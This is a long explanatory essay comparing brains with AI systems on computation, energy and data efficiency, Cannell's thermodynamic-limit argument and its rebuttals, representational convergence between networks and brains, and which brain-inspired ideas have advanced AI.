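To compare the two in arithmetic operations, we need to know how many operations per second would be enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith (2020) addressed this question in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, using four methods and consulting more than 30 experts.

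| Method | How it works | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing 0.1 to 1 signals a second, at 1 to 100 operations per signal | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Scale up from an image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Functional (retina) | Scale up from neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Limit | Divide the brain's 20 watts by the least energy an operation can take | At most about 10^21, for 8-bit numbers |
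| Communication | Compare the brain's internal traffic with that of computers | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which assumes that a model of the signals between cells is detailed enough. In the visual cortex version of the functional method, he starts from a classifier that needs 10^9 operations per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 operations per second. His middle case assumes that this work occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's neurons, and that a classifier fully as good as a person would need 100 times as many operations. These assumptions, which he calls "very made-up", give 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for the whole brain.

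The limit method uses Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. The method gives a loose upper bound, because the brain does not necessarily work by erasing bits as a chip does.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures. His estimates leave out memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit real computers more than arithmetic does.

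Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain, but the minimum could be far lower. He compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If it has 100,000, you know that many can span the river, but you don't know whether a better engineer could do it with a tenth as many.

The uncertainty also affects the energy comparison. At 10^15 operations per second, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, five times as many as Forethought's chips. At 10^17 it would be 500 times as efficient as the chips, and at 10^13 it would be one-twentieth as efficient.

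Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the central estimate adds up to 10^24 operations. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher and writer Jacob Cannell says that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 400 billion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, its training took about 4 × 10^23 operations, nearly half the brain's 32-year total. GPT-3 reasoned much worse than an educated adult, which suggests that the brain got more out of each operation. The evidence is weak, though, because Carlsmith's mechanistic range would put the brain's total anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26.

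### Data

The brain's clearest advantage over language models is how little text it needs. BabyLM, a yearly competition, asks researchers to train language models on amounts of text that a child might plausibly encounter. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) sets the limits at 100 million words for the main track and 10 million for the smaller one. GPT-3's 400 billion tokens amount to 4,000 for every word in the main track's limit, and later models have trained on trillions of tokens.

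Cannell used a more generous figure of 10 billion words for an older person, which assumes five words a second for 64 years without a pause. He still thought that models like GPT-3 would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as people do to match them. But words are a small part of what a person takes in. He estimated that all the images, sounds and other experiences of a lifetime come to about 10^15 bits, against 10^12 for GPT-3's text. That gives the person about a thousand times as much data, much of which helps to show what the words refer to.

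If the missing senses explained most of the gap, adding pictures to the text should help small models, but so far it hasn't helped much. In the previous BabyLM round, no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines, and none that learned through interaction beat the best text-only entries. These experiments were small, though, and captioned pictures provide far less than a child's experience.

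The entries that did well mostly changed how the model trains. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, and that it adapted which words it hid as training went on. The rules allow ten passes over the text and set no limit on compute, so entrants can use extra computation to help make up for the limited data.

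*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) had 18 teams, and encoder-only models won all three tracks. Unlike decoder-only models such as GPT-2, these models have no mask hiding later words. The winner on language understanding scored 60.99, but a GPT-2 model that finished seventh overall scored 60.75 on the same track, so this change in the flow of information made little difference. Both kinds are transformers, so the contest doesn't show how a quite different architecture would do with 100 million words.

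### Why a wasteful system can still be superhuman

An AI developer can make up for an inefficient design by using more chips and more training text, but a mathematician has only one brain and can't read a trillion words.

Energy is also cheap compared with labour. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a human worker costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy their body uses. A machine could therefore use a thousand times as much energy as the person it replaced, and that energy would still cost less than the person's wages. The chips would be an additional cost.

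AI's contributions to mathematics show that this kind of ability does not require a brain's layout. They don't show that the transformer is the better architecture, because the models also had far more text and computation to work with. The efficiency figures also reflect more than architecture. Energy per operation depends mainly on the chips and would hardly change if they ran a different network. The amount of data needed is better evidence about architecture, but it also depends on the training method and on whatever structure the genes give a newborn. So Zador and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they treat the waste of energy and data as a sign of the wrong architecture, although the difference in data needed gives their view some support.

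### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limits

Machines that exist today may all be poor designs, so comparisons with them can't settle how good the brain is. Cannell tried to answer the question from physics. Yudkowsky had put the brain about a million times above the thermodynamic limit on energy use, which would leave a great deal of room for better hardware. Cannell argued that there is very little:

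1. **Bits.** A switch has to hold its state against thermal noise. At 0.1 electronvolts it fails about 1% of the time, and reliable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, some fifty times Landauer's minimum.
2. **Wires.** Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses one such unit of energy to pass on a bit. That gives roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to the figure for real chips. The brain's wiring, carrying about 10 bits a second, would need about 1 watt.
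3. **Synapses.** The larger synapses do something like a multiplication at 8-bit precision. With analog signals, that precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers, which adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. Cannell puts the brain's actual budget at 10 watts, so it is within about a factor of ten of the minimum.
4. **Size.** The brain could probably be ten times smaller across, but the same heat would then have to escape through a hundredth of the surface.
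5. **Speed.** The same circuits would use 10 kilowatts at a million cycles a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. On a fixed energy budget, a designer can have a huge memory that works slowly or a small one that works fast, and Cannell thinks that learning needs the huge one.
6. **Circuits.** Neurons are so slow that people must recognise a picture in only a dozen to a hundred steps, so the circuits must be close to the smallest possible depth.
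7. **Data.** Deep-learning systems and brains seem to improve with experience along the same kind of curve. The game program AlphaZero reached champion level at Go after about 40,000 games, as many as Cannell thinks a professional plays in ten years, although it examined many more imagined positions for each real move.

Cannell concluded that no conventional machine with the same energy, size and experience could learn much more efficiently than the brain. If so, AI would use up most of the possible hardware gains just to match us, and have to become more like a brain to do so. He left out the methods people learn from their culture, and accepted that the brain is bad at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

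### The rebuttals

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a LessWrong writer called DaemonicSigil replied that a machine can recover most of the energy that holds a bit, and has to lose only Landauer's minimum even if the bit is very reliable. DaemonicSigil also argued that multiplication does not have to be analog, and put the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication at under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's model. Cannell answered that every conventional computer loses all the energy of the bit, and that a working multiplier also needs wires.

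Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, noted that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit along a wire, and that today's chips lose so much because their transistors need a far higher voltage than their wires do. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch, while about 0.7 millivolts would reliably carry a bit down a wire. Engineers use the higher voltage for both, and because the energy lost grows with the square of the voltage, the wires lose about half a million times more than necessary. Byrnes lists some possible remedies, such as tiny converters that raise the voltage at each transistor, and a few exist as laboratory prototypes. He doesn't expect chipmakers to adopt them soon.

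Another critic, spxtr, tested Cannell's model on a real cable. A 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt of signal loses about 0.9 watts as heat and can carry roughly 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as a lower bound. Cannell replied that his model fits thick cables if each tile is as long as the distance an electron travels between collisions. But the bound was supposed to hold for any ordinary wire, and it is less fundamental if the tile length can be adjusted.

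These exchanges were part of a public contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil each won $150, part of it from Cannell. Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) he wrote that the tile model now seemed "likely invalid", though the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy still seemed important.

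Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle escape Landauer's limit altogether. Cannell said his limits had only ever covered conventional machines, and agreed that he should have said so every time. Some physicists share his doubts about reversible computing. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says his colleagues in statistical physics regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter. He also thinks it is reasonable to presume that evolution optimised the brain for energy efficiency, because the brain uses so much energy. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), finds it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. Both could be right, since evolution may have made the brain about as energy-efficient as cells allow while leaving it far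 from the physical limit.

For architecture, the most important objection is that efficient hardware can run an inefficient algorithm. One commenter on Cannell's post complained that he had in effect measured how much brain it takes to simulate one brain. Even if each synapse does its multiplication with the least possible energy, the brain might still do a thousand times more multiplications than its tasks require.

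Another commenter gave an example of how slow parts can force a wasteful method. A programmer who has to compute the sine of a number in two clock cycles must store an enormous table of answers. With ten cycles, a much smaller table is enough, and with 200 cycles no table is needed. Neurons have time for so few steps that the brain may rely on the equivalent of huge tables, and a design with fast parts could replace some of them with short calculations. Cannell replied that methods with many steps in a row lose their advantage once you count the energy used to fetch data from distant memory. The commenter answered that a machine could combine a large parallel processor with a small fast one for sequential work. Nobody has shown how much of thinking would benefit from such a design.

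Cannell's prediction that AI must become brain-like has a similar weakness. Future chips may well put memory and arithmetic in the same place, as synapses do, because that saves energy. A third commenter pointed out that programmers could run the same software on such a chip and barely notice the change. The hardware would become more brain-like without any change to the network's architecture.

Cannell called his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. His point about circuits shows that the brain solves visual problems in few steps, but a network with few steps can still be far wider than it needs to be. Even if he were entirely right about energy, other architectures could need much less computation.

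### Forethought's estimate

Forethought tried to estimate how much room for improvement remains in both software and hardware. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts a tenfold gain in efficiency the same as having ten times as many chips.

| Source of progress | Possible gain | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10^12 | 10^5 to reach the brain's efficiency at learning, then 10^4 to 10^10 beyond it |
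| Chip technology | About 10^6 | Landauer's limit would allow about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, against 10^13 today |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10^5 | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold, and solar power raises the total supply 3,000-fold |

Together these gains would multiply effective compute by about 10^23, and capturing all of the sun's energy would multiply it by another 10^9. The chip figure assumes that each operation erases about ten bits. Forethought left out regulation and other human constraints, and described the note as rough.

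The software estimate matters most for judging the brain's design. Its first part divides the 10^29 operations that Forethought expected for GPT-6 by 10^24 for a human lifetime, a gap of 10^5. The GPT-6 figure extends the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the lifetime figure matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain over about 30 years. With his mechanistic range, the gap could be from 10^3 to 10^7. The calculation also assumes that one of GPT-6's operations is about as useful as one of the brain's, but no single ratio can hold across tasks for AI systems that contribute to research mathematics and cannot reliably count coffee mugs.

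The second part is much less secure. Forethought took it from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). In a discussion of that paper, one of its authors said they had asked various people to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain, then had others review the answers. The author called the estimates "especially speculative". They reflect what some informed people expect, but nobody derived them from a limit on algorithms, as the chip figure was derived from Landauer's principle.

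Only some of this supposed room for improvement is in the architecture. Two of Forethought's reasons are that people spend little of their lives on focused study and that much of what they learn from is poor. A developer could fix both while keeping the brain's architecture. Forethought also cites the large differences in ability between people. Since human brains share the same basic architecture, these differences are better evidence for what tuning, growth and learning can add than for what a new architecture could.

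## Do brains and machines arrive at the same solutions?

Another way to judge the brain's architecture is to see whether engineers arrive at the same one independently. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes separately because both have to move through water. If evolution and engineers likewise keep finding the same designs for thinking, the problem probably determines the solution, and an architecture far better than the brain's is less likely to exist.

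This inference works only if the engineers did not copy the brain and the match is in the architecture. Two systems can have similar abilities, or hold similar information, and still have quite different architectures.

### What different brains have in common

*Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) distinguishes contingent features, which depend on accidents of history, from convergent ones, which keep appearing because some constraint or mathematical principle favours them.

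The layout of a brain seems to be largely an accident of evolution. The brains of birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 340 million years and have obviously different structures. Octopuses have extra clusters of neurons that control their eight arms independently. Yet all these animals learn by association, avoid predators and make decisions in broadly similar ways.

One convergent feature is the threshold unit, which sums its weighted inputs and responds strongly only when the total passes a certain level. Its use in AI is weak evidence of convergence, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts designed the first artificial version as a model of a neuron. But networks of genes that regulate each other inside a cell also respond in a threshold-like way, though they work through entirely different molecules.

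A second convergent feature is a rule about wiring. If you take a block of N elements out of a larger network, the number of connections C between the block and the rest follows

C = k·N^p

where k is the average number of links per element and p is a number between 0 and 1. If p were 0.75, a block 16 times as large would have only 8 times as many outside connections. Computer chips follow this rule, and so do the nervous system of a millimetre-long worm and the human cortex. In both nervous systems, p is close to the value expected of an efficient hierarchy. However, the rule reflects the cost of physical wires, so it constrains hardware much more than the software that runs on it. A chip that obeys it can still run a transformer.

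Birds and mammals have similar minds despite very different brain layouts, which could also count against radically better architectures, since layout may not matter much. But both kinds of brain consist of neurons and evolved to meet similar needs, so they could also share the same limitations. Solé and Seoane raise the possibility that the range of "alien minds" is narrow. They expected true machine intelligence to need a body and an evolutionary history among other agents, but AI systems trained largely on text have since contributed to research mathematics without either.

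### Edge detectors and grid cells

Early vision is probably the clearest case of convergence between brains and machines. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to bars of light at particular angles. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across a whole picture. These filters start out random, but as the network learns to recognise objects, many in its first layer become detectors for edges at particular angles. Engineers borrowed the network's layered design from the visual system, but they did not specify these filters.

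The reason seems to lie in the images themselves. Solé and Seoane cite Stephens and colleagues, who analysed natural images with methods from statistical physics and found that edge-detecting filters pick out the images' simplest and most salient features. Starting with edges therefore makes sense for any system that has to describe such images compactly, whatever its architecture.

The agreement weakens in later layers. A 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, cited in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), tested whether layers from one trained vision network could replace those of another. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty searched 35 networks for units that respond mainly to faces, scenes, bodies or words, using the standard test for finding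 such regions in a human brain. They found such units, but the units' selectivity differed systematically from that of the human visual cortex.

The match in navigation was more surprising and more disputed. A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever an animal stands at one of many points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained an LSTM to track a simulated animal's position from its speed and turns. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like firing patterns, although the network was not trained to produce them.

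Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested in 2022 how far this depended on the designers' choices. They trained thousands of networks on similar tasks. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units, and those that did had particular settings. The most important setting was the form of the network's output. Some networks had to imitate place cells, neurons that each fire in one part of a room. Grids appeared in these networks when the designers gave the imitated cells a particular response curve, but not in networks that had to output plain coordinates.

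Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had published a mathematical theory of grid cells, replied that grids had appeared in exactly the cases their theory predicted. This answers the complaint that the result is fragile or mysterious, but it doesn't restore the case for convergence. If the task of navigating determined the solution, grids should appear however the designer encoded position. Place cells are also a finding about brains, so the networks that developed grids had been given part of the brain's solution in advance.

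### Predicting brain recordings

Researchers have made a much broader comparison by using networks to predict what brains do. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the procedure behind Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks vision models. Researchers show monkeys and a network the same images. They use 90% of the images to fit a linear formula that predicts the response at each recording site in the monkeys' brains from the activity in one layer of the network, then test the formula on the other 10%. They repeat this with different splits and usually report the layer that predicts best.

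Language models have produced even more striking scores. According to Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI*, cognitive scientists at MIT reported in 2021 that transformers predicted nearly 100% of the variance in brain recordings of people processing language, after adjusting for noise, and did far better than other kinds of language model. The engineers who developed the transformer had not been trying to imitate the brain, so the match looked like real convergence. Neuroscientists have since suggested that brains might implement something like the transformer's attention mechanism through astrocytes (cells that support neurons) or brief changes in synapses, but Murray found no conclusive evidence that any brain circuit does so.

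The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that a network can predict brain activity well without sharing the brain's mechanism, because the predictions are only correlations. A network that recognises a cat by its fur might predict the activity of neurons that respond to its outline, since fur and cat-shaped outlines usually occur together. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) tested this argument in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, using recordings from monkeys that had seen objects on random backgrounds. They gave four networks either the image the monkey saw or one showing the same object from the same angle on a different background. Changing the background reduced the prediction scores by more than half, though it should hardly have mattered if the predictions depended on recognising the object.

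Another test used neurons to predict the features of networks, as well as the reverse. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar showed monkeys and networks 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The networks predicted the monkeys' neurons fairly well, but many of the networks' features were hard to predict from the neurons. Comparisons between monkeys showed no such gap. A network with many features may need only a few of them to predict a neuron, while the rest do something the brain does not. The features that did match were also better at predicting behaviour, so the overlap between brains and networks is probably real but partial.

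Researchers who build these models have responded by asking for stricter tests. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should match a brain as closely as another brain does. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) adds that the formula linking a model to a brain should be the same kind needed to link two animals' brains, since a more flexible formula could hide real differences.

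On one common measure, though, the best vision models already match a brain as well as another brain does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people who watched about 1,000 short videos. With linear prediction, the best models equalled or beat the match between one person and another in nearly every visual region, and several very different models were effectively tied. Höfling and colleagues then checked whether a model layer that matched one region also had that region's typical pattern of similarities to all the other regions. These patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

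Some of the evidence goes beyond correlation. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) notes that researchers can use a network to design an image that should strongly activate a chosen neuron, then test whether it does. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues similarly used a language model to choose sentences that raised or lowered activity in people's language areas. These methods test predictions about new cases, but the results are weaker as evidence of a shared mechanism, because surprising sentences were among those that raised activity, and many other theories would also predict that.

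A better way to separate rival theories is to test them on images or other inputs for which their models make different predictions, as a review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte recommends (summarised in Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication*, 2026). The dispute about methods is still active. CCN's *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2026) lists Bowers and Martin Schrimpf, the leader of the work on Brain-Score, among the organisers of a debate on it at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference in August 2026.

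### The Platonic representation hypothesis

AI models may also be converging with each other. A model's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes internally for that input, and two inputs are close together if their lists are similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow, so inputs that are close together in one network tend to be close together in another. It suggests that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

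Their most striking evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours according to each model. The score for an item is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common,

s = |N_vision ∩ N_language| / k

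where N is each model's set of neighbours and k is the size of the set, here ten. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models, although neither kind had trained on the other's data.

Koepke and colleagues measured a score of 0.135 for one such pair of models, which means that an average of 1.35 of the ten neighbours were the same, compared with about 0.1 by chance. That overlap is still far from a shared representation of the world.

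Some of the apparent convergence was an artefact of model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that measures comparing the whole arrangement of items give positive scores even to unrelated representations, and that these scores rise as models use more numbers to represent each item. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, reran the whole analysis each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

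Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Under centred kernel alignment, a common measure of overall arrangement, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place items.

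Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle only because the set contains nothing closer. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million. The nearest neighbour was then a car in the same pose for the vision model, and a caption about the same model of car for the language model. The agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is less than one shared neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept their agreement as the set grew.

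A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance with so many candidates, but identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Koepke and colleagues found that richer captions did not close the gap, which weakens the defense that language models can't match details, such as pose, that captions leave out. They also found that agreement levels off for recent, stronger language models.

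*Dogs aren't Cars* separates agreement about categories from agreement about individual images and finds that centred kernel alignment, a similarity score, mostly measures agreement about categories when a test set covers many of them. Two systems can therefore score as similar even if they represent individual images differently. In the paper's experiments with vision models, those that agreed most closely had the lowest capacity, the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis would suggest.

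There is also a philosophical objection to calling the shared structure a model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the disjunction problem. If a state inside a network responds to dogs and sometimes to wolves, it could represent "dog" with occasional mistakes, or "dog or wolf" with none. If two networks shared that state, measuring their similarity wouldn't show what the state represents. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging to.

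### Similar representations, different architectures

Even complete agreement between representations would not show that architectures converge, because the training data can produce that agreement. "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" appear in similar sentences, so any model that predicts English well has to treat them alike most of the time. More generally, a good predictor must end up in different internal states after two passages with different likely continuations, but it can use similar states when the likely continuations are the same. These requirements come from the text, and a transformer can meet them with attention while a recurrent network can meet them with its hidden state.

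The study by Höfling and colleagues includes a nearly controlled comparison of architectures. OpenAI trained several versions of its model CLIP on the same 400 million captioned images, some with a convolutional network and some with a transformer. Versions of both kinds were among the models that best matched the brain. Höfling and colleagues also cite Conwell and colleagues, who found that very different architectures can match the brain about equally well, and that the variety of a model's training images, its "visual diet", had the most consistent influence on the match.

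If this is typical, we can learn little about which architecture to build from how closely each one resembles the brain. CCN's *Community Event* (2025) describes a debate over a strong version of the idea, called the universal representation hypothesis. It holds that people share the representations that different networks have in common, but not those peculiar to one network. The organisers noted that if this were true, comparing models to find the most brain-like one would be futile.

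Shared data also weakens the claim that the searches were independent. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and they chose what to photograph and how to caption it, so the data already reflects how people divide up the world. A language model may resemble a human brain because it learned from text that human brains produced.

Brains and networks may reach similar representations by different kinds of learning. Most networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each weight should change. According to The Brief (2026), Joséphine Raugel and colleagues found that these correction signals predicted activity in higher visual areas, but their order and timing did not fit the brain's hierarchy.

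Convergence might limit the number of useful ways to represent dogs, wolves and days of the week, but it doesn't determine how much data or energy a system needs to learn them, which leaves a good deal of room for better architectures. An architecture that learned the same representations from as few words as a child hears would be a very large improvement, and none of these findings suggests that it is impossible.

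## Which ideas taken from the brain have improved AI?

A child learns language from far fewer words than any current model does, so the brain is an obvious place to look for a better architecture. Borrowing from the brain has produced advances in AI before, but less often than the neuroscientists who recommend it tend to suggest. Convolution is the clearest case of a successful architecture that engineers took from a discovery about the brain. Several other famous examples came from psychology or engineering, and people noticed the resemblance to the brain later.

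The neural network is the biggest and oldest idea AI has taken from the brain. McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the neuron in 1943, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a machine that learned by adjusting the connections between such units. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, notes that many approaches in AI still rest on the idea that a network stores information in the strengths of its connections. But every neural network, including the transformer, shares that idea, so it can't explain why one architecture works better than another.

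### Five famous examples

| Idea | What it changes | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Architecture | Recordings from the visual cortex |
| Learning from prediction errors | Training method | Theories of animal learning; the match with dopamine neurons came later |
| Experience replay | Training method | Engineering; the match with the hippocampus came later |
| Dropout | Training method | Engineering, with an analogy to sexual reproduction |
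| Attention | Architecture | Machine translation; the name comes from psychology |

Hubel and Wiesel called their bar-detecting neurons "simple cells", and also found "complex cells" that respond even if the bar moves a little. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network from alternating layers modelled on the two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network by backpropagation at the end of the 1980s. Such networks, called convolutional networks, apply the same small filter across the whole picture, so they have to learn an edge detector only once. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights, whereas connecting every pixel of a 28-by-28 picture to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 614,656 weights. Engineers added this exact copying of filters themselves, since the cortex has to grow or learn each of its detectors separately.

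This borrowed structure helps most when data is scarce. In 2020, a team at Google found that transformers did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million. With enough examples, a network can learn much of what convolution builds in.

The history of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, runs largely the other way. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method for learning to predict rewards, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. After each step, the program calculates a prediction error,

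δ = r + g·V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward it just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the future rewards it predicted before and after the step, and g is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. It then moves V(s) a little in the direction of δ. If a light always comes before a drop of juice, the surprise gradually moves from the juice to the light.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found the same pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. The neurons fired at unexpected juice, later fired at the signal that predicted it, and went quiet when the juice didn't arrive. The theory helped neuroscientists understand the recordings, which can't have inspired it. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador and colleagues acknowledge that Sutton and Barto worked independently, but still count prediction errors among the insights that engineers extracted from neuroscience.

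Experience replay stores a program's past experiences and trains it on them again. Long-Ji Lin proposed it in the early 1990s to help programs learn more from each experience. A few years later, neuroscientists reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had been active together in a maze became active together again during sleep. DeepMind used replay in its Atari-playing program in 2015 and called the method biologically inspired. Without replay, the program's score on the game Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10. The program replayed experiences at random, to avoid learning from long runs of nearly identical frames, while the hippocampus often replays events in order.

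Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular partners. The essay in The Transmitter links it to the way synapses fail to transmit some signals. In their 2014 paper, Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues compared it to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes and so favours genes that work well in many combinations. Synapses are unreliable, but the resemblance does not show that the idea came from the brain.

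Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to machine translation in 2014 so that a recurrent network would not have to compress a long sentence into a fixed-size memory. Zador and colleagues say that attention draws on the cortex's principle of directing processing resources to relevant inputs. That principle is too general for an engineer to derive a design from it, since a library catalogue also directs effort to relevant items. According to the essay in The Transmitter, a transformer scores the relationship between every pair of words, whereas human attention changes how the brain processes information based on what a person expects or intends.

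Three of these five ideas are training methods that work with many architectures. The only clear architectural borrowing on the list is convolution, which is no longer essential even in vision.

### Why the transformer counts as a departure

Before 2017, the more brain-like option for language was the recurrent network. The brain keeps track of the recent past partly through continuing activity in loops of neurons, and a recurrent network's hidden state works in a loosely similar way. Vaswani and colleagues then introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence.

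A transformer has no continuing activity between one token and the next. Its working memory is the text, which grows with every token it writes, though in practice programs save the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recalculating them. The transformer also replaces time with numbered positions. The essay in The Transmitter says that ChatGPT, when asked to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, could not do so without running a separate program.

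The attention step is also hard to build from neurons. An ordinary layer multiplies activity by connection strengths, which is roughly what synapses do. Attention multiplies a query by a key, and both are activity that the network has just computed.

Abandoning recurrence made training easier. When a recurrent network learns from an error at the end of a passage, the correction has to pass back through every step. If each step shrinks the correction by 10%, less than one thirty-thousandth of it remains after 100 steps. Attention gives the correction a direct route to any earlier position. Attention-based networks took over language modelling after recurrence, one of the most brain-like features of earlier networks, was removed.

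Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist and the roadmap's first author, has conceded much of this. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), he described transformers as almost a counterexample to the successes of NeuroAI, the field that combines neuroscience and AI. The roadmap also suggests that brief changes in synapses could serve the same function as a transformer's context window, but this is another parallel drawn after engineers had already built transformers.

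Recurrence has since returned to some language models because a growing memory uses a lot of computing resources. But according to the essay in The Transmitter, it is doubtful that the newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba, have clear parallels in neuroscience either. Digital computers make it easy to use operations, like the LSTM's gates, that would be awkward to implement in biological circuits.

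### The case for returning to the brain

Zador has argued for more borrowing for several years. Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, called neuroscience an important driver of AI and asked for investment in basic research that joins the two. The 2026 roadmap is more specific. It came out of a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers, and it pairs three faults of current AI with principles from the brain:

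- **AI copes badly with the physical world.** Animals' brains evolved together with their bodies, and springy tendons do some of the work of controlling a limb. Engineers usually design a robot's body and its controller separately. Zador and colleagues want them to design both together, and to train robots to predict the results of their own actions.
- **A model generally stops learning once training ends.** In the brain, the hippocampus quickly stores single episodes, the cortex slowly extracts what they have in common, and replay during sleep helps to transfer memories from one to the other. Fast and slow systems also share control. A reflex steadies the eyes within about 10 milliseconds of a head movement, and the cerebellum corrects that reflex over hours or days if someone gets new glasses.
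- **AI uses too much energy and data.** Only about 0.1% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. They communicate through brief spikes, and the same synapses both store information and compute with it.

The second of these is probably the most promising for architecture. A model that could learn a new fact quickly without damaging what it already knew would be very useful, and the hippocampus and cortex together do something like this. But the roadmap presents these as principles to develop, and includes no controlled experiments showing how much each would help. Its targets are models with several memory systems within five years, and an AI supercomputer that uses less than a kilowatt in 10 to 20 years.

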